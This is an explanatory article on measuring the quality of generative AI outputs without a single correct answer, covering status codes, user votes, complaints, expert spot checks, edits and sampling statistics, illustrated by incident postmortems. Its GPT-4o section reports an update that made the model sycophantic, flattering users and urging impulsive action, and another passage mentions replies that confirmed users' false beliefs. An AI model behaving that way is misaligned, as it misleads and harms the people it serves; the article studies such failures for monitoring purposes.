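# Establishing ground truth for generative AI outputs that have no single correct answer

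## What ground truth means when many answers are acceptable

Ground truth is the judgement or fact that counts as correct when someone scores an AI system's output. In older kinds of machine learning, it was usually one label from a fixed set, such as "fraudulent" or "not fraudulent" for a payment. A generative system's free-text reply has no such label, so the people who run the system need another source of ground truth to measure how often its replies are good. They may use the behaviour of users, the verdicts of people who read a sample of replies, example answers that experts prepared in advance, the documents on which a reply should be based, or a written list of criteria.

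An imaginary online shop uses an assistant to answer 10,000 customer questions about refunds a day. The assistant works from the shop's short refund policy, which gives customers 30 days from delivery to return goods and excludes anything sold as "final sale". A customer writes that her boots arrived three weeks ago and pinch, and asks whether she can send them back. The assistant answers in a few sentences, which nobody at the shop reads before she does. If one answer in fifty misstated the policy, 200 customers a day would get wrong information. Checking every answer at two minutes each would take more than 330 hours of work a day.

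### What software can count

The shop knows a good deal about its assistant without reading anything. Infrastructure signals are automatic measurements of whether a service is running, and Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for engineers who run large services, recommends four above all others. Latency is the time the service takes to handle a request. Traffic is the demand on the service, usually measured for a website in requests per second. The error signal is the rate of requests that fail, and saturation is how full the service is, measured on its scarcest resource, such as memory.

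Errors mostly come from status codes, the three-digit numbers that web servers send with each reply. In IANA's official list, the *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, a code in the 200s means the server received, understood and accepted the request. A code in the 400s points to a fault in the request, and one in the 500s means the server failed to fulfil an apparently valid request.

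These signals suit automatic alarms because engineers can define them before the first request arrives, they take little compute, and they exist for every request instead of a sample. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an alarm rule from Microsoft's systems that raises a high-severity incident if more than 4% of calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. Someone had to choose the 4% and the 60 minutes, and a lower threshold or a shorter window would set off more false alarms. Once those numbers are set, software can apply the rule without further judgement.

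### Wrong answers that count as successes

Now suppose the boots were a final-sale item and the assistant promises a refund anyway. The server received the question and sent a well-formed reply two seconds later with code 200, so all four signals look normal. Google's engineers recognized this kind of failure in ordinary software. Their definition of errors includes a success code "coupled with the wrong content", which they say only end-to-end tests can detect. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services built on language models, likewise criticizes current monitoring tools for counting a reply as a success if it carries code 200 and arrives in time, even when the model made up its contents.

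In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) describes a real case similar to the refund example. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable. Bajaj notes that no part of the system compared the chatbot's claims with the policy before the passenger read them.

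The fault can lie outside the language model. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four queries to a commercial people-search service, varying only spelling and format. A search for the job level "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 records when the range was in the vendor's comma format. Replacing "vp" with "vice_president" returned none. Keeping "vp" but writing the range with a hyphen returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no company size, because the server had silently dropped the size filter. All four replies had code 200 and no error message. A careful user might be suspicious of zero records, but 160,884 records look like a normal result.

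It is hard to say how often this happens. Chen and colleagues studied incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024 and found that in 14.5% of the high-severity ones involving generative AI, the service returned invalid output without reporting an error. That figure includes faulty content filters; poor response quality alone made up 10.7%. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of all generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Some of that gap probably exists because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The database includes only incidents that a person or monitor noticed, so the figures exclude wrong answers that went undetected.

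### What practitioners report

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how people in the field see the problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops from April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. It sorts its findings into six kinds of monitoring. Operational monitoring covers whether a system "maintains consistent service" across its infrastructure. Functionality monitoring covers whether it continues to work as intended.

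Status codes and response times are part of operational monitoring. Whether the customer got the right answer about her boots mainly concerns functionality, although Rao and colleagues put "high-quality outputs" under human factors instead. They admit that their categories overlap. A shop with a full set of infrastructure signals may therefore have complete operational monitoring but no functionality monitoring.

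Rao and colleagues list the lack of high-quality ground truth datasets after deployment among the barriers to functionality monitoring. They quote a reviewed paper that describes such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop participants also wanted baselines, as well as thresholds for how far quality may fall before someone intervenes. These thresholds depend on ground truth, because nobody can set a limit of, say, 4% bad answers without a way to count them.

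NIST's staff collected opinions, partly from near-verbatim notes, and did not measure any system's error rate. Their document is good evidence that practitioners feel the lack of ground truth, but it does not establish how many wrong answers reach users because of it.

### Why an exact answer may be missing

The phrase "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" conflates different problems. An exact answer may be missing because several answers are acceptable, because the one true answer is expensive to establish, or because the quality in question is partly a matter of judgement. Scoring an output objectively means something different in each case. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2013) separates eight senses of "objective", all of them matters of degree, and argues that none can replace the others.

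If the boots in the earlier example arrived on 15 May, were not on final sale, and today is 5 June, then "You can return them until 14 June" and "Yes, you have nine days left" are both good answers. A word-for-word comparison with either one would mark the other wrong. *Evaluating quality and reliability in generated outputs*, a guide for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), acknowledges that nobody can define a single correct answer for many generative tasks. Among other things, it suggests listing the facts that a correct reply must contain and checking for those, however they are phrased.

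Open-ended requests, which allow several valid responses, are common, at least in general chat. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used a language model to sort 37,426 short English queries that people had typed to a chatbot. The model classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended. More than half of the open-ended queries asked for creative writing, so a refund desk would surely see a smaller share of open-ended requests, but even its replies could be worded in many ways.

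Where several answers are acceptable, "objective" can mean reproducible. Douglas calls this procedural objectivity, meaning that the outcome is the same whoever carries out the procedure, as with a multiple-choice test graded from an answer key. A list of required facts comes close. Two strangers given the list "a return is possible; the deadline is 14 June" ought to reach the same verdict on either reply about the boots. But Douglas warns that a fixed procedure still reflects its designer's choices, even though it excludes the judgement of the person applying it. If whoever wrote the list forgot about final-sale items, everyone who used it would consistently pass the same wrong answers.

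In other cases, there is a single correct answer, but it is hard to obtain. A store's policy determines whether a customer may return a particular pair of boots, but somebody has to look up the delivery date and the terms of sale to find the answer. Sometimes the answer only becomes available later. In *Symptom-based alerting for machine learning*, a talk for engineers, Weichbrodt (2023) pointed out that a food delivery firm learns the true delivery time about an hour after predicting it, while for a parcel it takes days. A company that turns a customer away as a likely fraudster may never find out whether it was right.

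For facts like these, "objective" can mean tied to evidence. Douglas calls this convergent objectivity, meaning that several independent routes lead to the same result. If the order record and the courier's tracking page both show 15 May, and the policy allows 30 days, the deadline is 14 June, and one careful person can establish that without a vote. The sources must be independent, though. If the shop's help page and its assistant both draw on last year's policy, they will give the same wrong answer.

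Looking up more records will not settle whether the reply was clear, or patient enough with an irritated customer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of their examples, 31,250 judgements in all, and those people often disagreed about which of two responses to an open-ended query was better. For such questions, "objective" can mean at most that competent people, judging independently, agree. Douglas calls this concordant objectivity and thinks the agreement is more impressive when people reach it without rigid rules steering them. Agreement still leaves "the chance of a group illusion". Somebody also has to decide who is competent, and a panel of the shop's own staff might find a curt refusal perfectly clear.

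Most real outputs raise all of these problems together. The reply about the boots gives a deadline that someone could look up, but it could have been worded differently, and people may disagree about its tone. A single mark for "correct" doesn't show whether the reviewer was scoring the deadline, the wording or the tone.

### What does reduce to yes or no

Some aspects of a reply's quality are clearly right or wrong. Software can test whether the reply is in a valid format, whether its link to the policy page opens, and whether the date in it equals the delivery date plus 30 days. These checks have the same advantages as infrastructure signals, and the shop could run them on all 10,000 replies.

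How much they can cover depends partly on how people write down their requirements. In the main experiment of *SilentProbe*, which covered services from 27 vendors, Li and colleagues sent 219 requests with deliberately altered values. When the vendor had declared the permitted values in machine-checkable form, a bad value produced an explicit error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in prose for human readers, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. For one kind of vocabulary, which the documentation illustrated only by example, twelve language models got the value wrong in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the full list to the machine-readable description, the models made the mistake in 0 of 89 attempts. (Several of the researchers work for the company whose platform carried the requests, though they have released the records of every call.) The shop can write "30 days from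 delivery" in machine-readable form but would struggle to do the same with "be considerate".

People have taken yes-or-no checking furthest in computer code, because programmers can write tests that a program either passes or fails. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, scores AI agents this way. In a study by the research organisation METR, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance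 to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now, but it shows how much of the maintainers' standard the tests left out.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests that are "overly strict" because they were written to confirm one particular change, so they fail sound solutions that take another route. The shop's date check has both faults. It would pass a rude reply that names 14 June and fail a reply that says "you have nine days left".

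## Signals from deployed systems and their users

The shop could automate its date check because somebody had already thought of wrong dates. Nobody can write a check for a fault they haven't thought of, so users often find those faults instead. They vote a reply down, complain about it, rewrite it or give up on the assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published detailed accounts of times when their products got worse. These accounts cover seven faults in three incidents, including which signal revealed each fault, which signals did not, and how long the repair took.

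Both companies were explaining failures their customers already knew about. A company has little reason to publish anything when an internal test stops a bad update before release. Such reports therefore probably make internal tests look worse, and complaints look more useful, than they would if companies reported every fault.

### Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude. From 5 August, one bug sent some requests to the Sonnet 4 model, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests among its servers, increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so one user could get poor replies throughout a conversation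 while another noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

The other two bugs appeared in late August. A misconfiguration occasionally made the model produce out-of-place text, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. The second bug surfaced when a rewrite of the code that picks each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular kind of chip. The fault sometimes made the system ignore the most probable word, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

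Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Engineers reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September, eight days after it began, and started deploying a fix for the routing error on 4 September, thirty days after that error began. They removed the compiler bug from one model the same day. They removed it from another on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug.

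Anthropic's usual safeguards include benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and releasing a change to a small group first. They missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a slip along the way need not change a test result. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores move around even when nothing is wrong. The rarity of the routing error made matters worse. Even if every misrouted reply had been wrong, a test using the same servers as customers would have lost at most 0.8 percentage points in early August. (How many replies someone must check to detect so rare a fault is a question for the next section.)

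Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. A thumbs-down or a bug report therefore both records a user's displeasure and gives engineers an example they can examine. Even a clear signal could be hard to interpret. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company did not immediately connect the two.

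Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, since a test run elsewhere may never pass through the faulty router.

Anthropic had a simpler remedy for the stray characters, adding tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Software can find Thai script without understanding the reply around it, so it can count a fault that users had discovered by reading. The tests need exceptions because a customer may have asked for a Thai translation. They also find only symptoms that somebody has already seen, and Anthropic describes no sign in the misrouted replies that software could detect as easily.

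### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline to three changes in the programming tool, which did not affect the underlying service.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. No benchmark could have settled how much quality programmers will give up for a faster answer, because that is a matter of preference, and someone had to ask them. Their behaviour alone would have been misleading, because most users stayed on the new default even though Anthropic had made the setting easier to find, and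 an analyst might have read that as contentment.

A bug in the handling of idle sessions was harder to find. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, it kept clearing reasoning on every turn after that, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated changes also hid the symptom when engineers tried to reproduce it. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

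This bug did change something that software counts, because sessions stopped reusing stored input. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reported that their usage limits were running out too fast. On its own, though, that would have looked like a billing problem, not a sign that Claude was forgetting things.

The last change, released on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and ran a broader set of evaluations on the edited prompts. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

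Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much their results usually vary, so readers can't tell how surprising the 3% drop was. If a company runs enough tests, one of them will show a drop by chance. This drop appeared for two different models, which makes chance less likely, and withdrawing one sentence had little downside. Of the seven faults, this is the only one that a company says an evaluation exposed, and engineers ran that evaluation while investigating users' complaints.

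Those complaints had lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Anthropic says, in almost the same words it had used the previous September, that it could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. Each change had affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. InfoQ adds, citing Fortune, that some users felt "gaslit" by an early response implying that nothing was wrong.

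### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's incident differed from both of these because the people who tried the faulty version liked it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, though none of its launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. An A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, suggested that users liked the update. But some of the expert testers who spend time with each new model reported that it felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the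 model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. If the employees are right, the experts had identified the fault and the company gave their judgement less weight than the numbers.

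Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from delighted users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In April, users objected because the model had suddenly become much worse than the one they were used to, and their complaints did little to show that the earlier one was also bad.

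| Incident | What exposed the faults | What missed them | From release to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Complaints | Benchmarks, engineers' spot checks, trial releases to small groups | 8 to 30 days |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Complaints; for the word limit, a broader set of evaluations | Code review, automated tests, staff use, the original evaluations | 4 to 34 days |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Expert testers before launch; user feedback and internal monitoring afterwards | Offline evaluations, A/B test | 4 days to the start of the rollback |

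It seems to have mattered how widely a fault spread. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the update reached them within two days. The misrouting initially affected fewer than 1% of requests and continued for a month.

### Votes and the people who cast them

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether one user was pleased with one reply, but users rarely vote. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra examined nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers using an AI assistant inside Google. The programmers exchanged about 36,000 messages with it and voted on about 200 replies, or 0.6%. At that rate, the shop would get 60 votes a day on its 10,000 answers. People chatting for fun may vote more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that when Meta opened a research chatbot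 to the public in 2022, 31% of users voted at least once, and they approved 2.6% of its messages and disapproved of 2.2%.

Asking people how often they vote suggests a higher rate than the logs do. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and 53% of those who had ever voted said they did so at least about half the times they used it. That figure isn't directly comparable with the logs, because a single session can contain many replies, but it is a reason to count votes instead of asking about them.

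Votes carry information about the quality of replies. Independent reviewers of the Meta chatbot's messages rated the ones that users had liked as "good" more often than the rest, and the disliked ones much less often. But the percentage of positive votes can differ from the percentage of good replies if dissatisfied users vote more often than satisfied ones. Suppose that 9,000 of the shop's 10,000 replies are good, that 1% of satisfied customers vote, and that 10% of dissatisfied ones do. The shop gets 90 votes up and 100 down, so only 47% of its votes are positive even though 90% of its replies are good.

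If *q* is the true share of good replies, *a* the chance that a satisfied customer votes and *b* the chance that a dissatisfied one does, then the positive share of votes is *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*). The shop would also see 47% if only 47% of replies were good and all customers were equally likely to vote. Collecting ten times as many votes would not help the shop tell these cases apart.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a deployment where the raw votes implied 34% quality and a corrected estimate gave 83%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it comes from an earlier publication on the same correction method, and the 83% appears to be the method's output, with no independent reading of the replies to confirm it.

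In their own experiment, they took a public collection of model replies, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulated users who voted selectively. The plain average of the votes was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic and weights the results by how common the topic really is. With added assumptions about how readily people vote, the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points. Without those assumptions, the versions they tried were off by 22 to 33 points.

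The assumptions therefore matter a great deal. Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can derive them from how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. But in the formula above, both numbers depend on the quality of the replies and on people's readiness to vote. The operator still needs outside knowledge of one of these to work out the other, and the obvious way to get it is to check some replies that nobody voted on.

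Even if everyone voted, votes would be an imperfect measure of quality because users can approve of responses that mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 Claude conversations with user votes for those that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message in a romance. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. Votes can therefore reflect harm that users have noticed, but users who have come to believe something false have no reason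 to vote down the response that misled them.

Trends in votes are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found these patterns becoming more common in the voting data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not determine whether Claude or its voters had changed. If a model makes fewer simple mistakes, people who used to vote about them stop voting, and votes about everything else make up a larger share of the total.

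When votes are scarce, the user's next message can be checked for signs of annoyance or thanks. Nam and colleagues had a language model do this, and it found a signal in about 8% of messages, overwhelmingly negative. Its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a sample. The method can't assess a reply that ends the conversation, so it would miss a customer who reads a wrong answer about her boots and leaves. It also doesn't measure correctness. The researchers acknowledge that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with a subtly wrong one.

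### Why the A/B test approved a bad update

Random assignment in an A/B test removes part of the bias that arises because only some users vote. Both groups contain about the same mix of voters and non-voters. If the new version doesn't change who votes, a higher share of thumbs-up shows that it pleases more people, even though neither group's percentage is a fair estimate of quality.

OpenAI compares model versions by thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. For the April update, it had also added thumbs votes to the training signals. Because training rewarded the kind of reply that attracts a thumbs-up, the model was likely to do well on a test that included thumbs votes, whether or not its answers had improved. The training signal and the test were therefore not the independent routes to the same result that Douglas's convergent objectivity requires.

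Patterns of use are similarly ambiguous. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who received the new version were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that when people return, it shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people also return to things that are bad for them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it weakens the case for treating daily visits as a sign of quality.

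The test may well have measured preference accurately. The update was a mistake by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Ground truth in this case was a written principle that conflicted with the average user's preference. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might narrow the gap between users' preferences and the Model Spec, but a long-term measure would still favor flattery if users kept enjoying it.

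### Complaints

People complain when a product falls short of what they expected, if they notice and care enough to write. The customer who bought final-sale boots will be pleased when the assistant wrongly tells her she can return them, and will complain when the shop refuses a refund, perhaps weeks later. Where no person reads the output, nobody may complain. A programmer quoted by InfoQ observed that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation, but in an automated sequence of tasks it goes unnoticed until something fails "3 tasks downstream".

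A company also can't tell from complaints how common a problem is, because it doesn't know how many users had the problem and didn't report it. Some users are always unhappy, so the company must decide how large a rise in complaints to take seriously. In August 2025, Anthropic took weeks to decide this. Counting complaints seems to work best for a sudden fault that affects many people in the same way.

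A single complaint can be more useful than the number of complaints. Anthropic says that people who sent examples through the tool's feedback command, or posted specific, reproducible ones online, enabled it to find and fix the faults of 2026. One outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. InfoQ reports that she found Claude had moved from studying code before changing it towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match. Few customers will do that much work, and a shop's customers couldn't, because each sees only their own conversation.

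### Expert spot checks before launch

In a spot check, people who know how a model should behave try it out and form an impression. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and has experienced designers who know the Model Spec well do them. Spot checks can catch faults that nobody specified in advance. For example, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but its testers still sensed that something was wrong.

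This one success doesn't show that testers' impressions are reliable, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they object to every second update, one correct objection means little. Impressions also come without a threshold, so a manager deciding whether to launch has only somebody's unease to weigh against a favourable A/B test. And a few hours of conversation will usually miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred, or one that appears only after the user has been away for an hour. Anthropic's engineers made spot checks before its 2025 incident, and its staff used Claude Code every day in 2026, but neither practice caught the bugs. In 2026 this was partly because, as InfoQ notes, staff were using different versions from the public.

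After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, and began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. As with the stray Thai characters, people first noticed the fault by reading replies, and it then became something to test for routinely. Unlike a test for Thai script, though, a test for sycophancy requires a judgement about each reply.

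### Overrides and corrections

A person overrides an AI system by stopping it or by rejecting or changing its output. Overrides are attractive as evidence because people produce them in the course of their work, without being asked for an opinion. But an override does not necessarily mean the output was bad.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows why it would be a mistake to treat every user interruption as a sign of a fault. The company used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to carry on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%). At most about half of the interruptions clearly suggest a fault, and some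 of those happened because the user had left out context.

The interruption rate also depends on how experienced users are. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let Claude act without approving each step rose from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic suggests that newcomers check each action beforehand and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. A company's interruption rate could therefore nearly double as its customers gain experience, even if the model stays the same.

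Edits are easier to interpret in medicine than elsewhere, because physicians often correct AI drafts and can also judge them. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, hospital clinicians used the AI's draft as a starting point for 58% of messages but saved no time overall. They may have valued the drafts for their phrasing or because starting from a blank page is tiring, and neither is strong evidence that the drafts were accurate. Adoption varies from place to place. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots rarely used such drafts and almost always had to edit them.

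Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a system that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. The average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was 34.4% for ear, nose and throat specialists and 8.3% in family practice. Yet when the ear, nose and throat specialists rated 26 of their drafts for errors, they gave every one full marks. Much of their rewriting therefore seems to have been a matter of style, though the numbers are small and the rated notes may not be the ones with editing data.

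An unedited draft is just as ambiguous. Physicians made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had individual editing data. In a separate set of 356 rated notes, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented information, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. The researchers recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes, partly to see whether physicians are becoming less vigilant. A falling edit rate could mean that the drafts are improving or that physicians have stopped checking them. *For the record*, a review of such systems, points out that to catch an omission, the reader has to recognize that something is absent, so omissions, the most common error in the study, may be especially easy to miss.

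## Human review of a sample

Votes, complaints and edits cover only the outputs people chose to react to, which may not represent the rest. The operator can avoid this problem by choosing outputs at random. The replies a reviewer reads then differ from the unread ones only by chance, and the operator can calculate the likely size of that difference with simple arithmetic. The shop can therefore read 400 of its 10,000 daily replies and draw conclusions about the other 9,600.

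### The steps

The shop must first decide what it wants a percentage of. "All replies about refunds that the assistant sent to customers in June" is a usable definition of the population, and it leaves out replies to test messages from the shop's own staff. The shop must also choose between counting replies and counting customers, because one customer in a long argument can receive forty replies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice when measuring how much rule-breaking content users see on Pinterest, an image-sharing site. They count views instead of posts, because one post may have a great many views and another none.

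Software can then draw the sample by giving every reply in the population a random number and passing the 400 with the lowest numbers to the reviewers. The first 400 replies on Monday morning would be an unsuitable sample because people who write then may be asking about weekend deliveries.

Before anyone reads the replies, the shop should shuffle those from the old and new versions of the assistant together and remove anything that shows which version wrote them, because a reviewer who has spent a month building the new version may go easier on it. Reviewers also need written instructions that settle predictable disagreements, such as whether a rude reply with the correct deadline counts as a failure, so that the final percentage reflects a single standard.

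Each reviewer then labels the replies alone and can answer "can't tell". Someone has to follow up on the replies left without a verdict. If reviewers skip the 40 hardest of 400 replies and find 18 failures among the other 360, the failure rate among the replies they judged is 5%. The rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 4.5%, if every skipped reply was fine, to 14.5%, if every one was bad.

### How much a sample can establish

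The last step is to estimate the failure rate from the labels, with an interval. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen replies failed, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It measures how far such a share typically differs from the true rate by chance. About 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. With 20 failures in 400 replies, *p* is 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points and the margin of error is about 2.1. The shop can report a failure rate of roughly 3% to 7%, or 300 to 700 bad replies a day.

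The size of the population hardly affects the margin of error. A random sample of 400 from the shop's 10,000 replies gives a margin only 2% narrower than a random sample of 400 from ten million. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many reviews.

The formula doesn't work when reviewers find no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. The shop can instead work out how high the true failure rate could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. If 1% of replies were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a clean sample of 300 is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 100 bad replies a day for this shop. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* reviews without a failure.

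| Replies reviewed | Margin if 5% fail | Upper limit if none fail | Chance of including no case of a fault in 0.8% of replies | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 3% | 45% | 3 |
| 400 | 2.1 points | 0.75% | 4% | 13 |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | 0.19% | under 0.001% | 53 |

Detecting a change takes more reviews than measuring a level, because both periods have a margin of their own. Suppose the share of good replies falls from 92% to 88%. By the usual convention, the shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change. The number it needs in each period is 

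*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 0.92 and 0.88, this comes to about 880 replies, or 29 hours of reading, per period. With 400 replies from each period, the shop would miss the drop about half the time. If a team reviews 100 replies a week and the percentage varies between 88 and 92, the variation is mostly due to chance.

Rare faults are hard to find by reviewing a random sample. The misrouted requests at Anthropic at first made up 0.8% of traffic, so a random sample of 400 would include about three of them on average, and none 4% of the time. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a bad reply. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught only 44% of the planted errors. If the shop's reviewers caught bad replies at the same rate, the chance that they would miss every case would rise from 4% to about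 24%.

Even if reviewers recognised three cases, these would look like ordinary bad replies. To notice the fault from the overall failure rate alone, such as a rise from 5% to 5.8%, the shop would need to review about 12,500 replies in each period, more than it sends in a day. Comparing servers would work much better, though somebody would first have to suspect them. If half of the misrouted replies were bad, reviewing 50 replies from each kind of server would make the difference obvious.

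Practitioners often leave this arithmetic out. Rao and colleagues recorded a workshop participant's complaint that measuring and recording uncertainty is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Reading more of the risky replies

In stratified sampling, the shop divides its replies into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 replies concern final-sale goods, where the assistant makes more mistakes. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of them. The shop instead reads 200 final-sale replies and 200 others, and finds 40 failures among the final-sale replies (20%) and 6 among the others (3%).

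Adding these up gives 46 failures in 400, or 11.5%, which is far too high because final-sale replies make up half the sample but only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3% = 4.7%. Reading extra final-sale replies narrows the margin of error for that group from about 12 points to 5.5, but the overall margin is slightly wider than a simple random sample would give (2.2 points against 2.1). To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the shop would have needed to read about 80 final-sale replies and 320 others.

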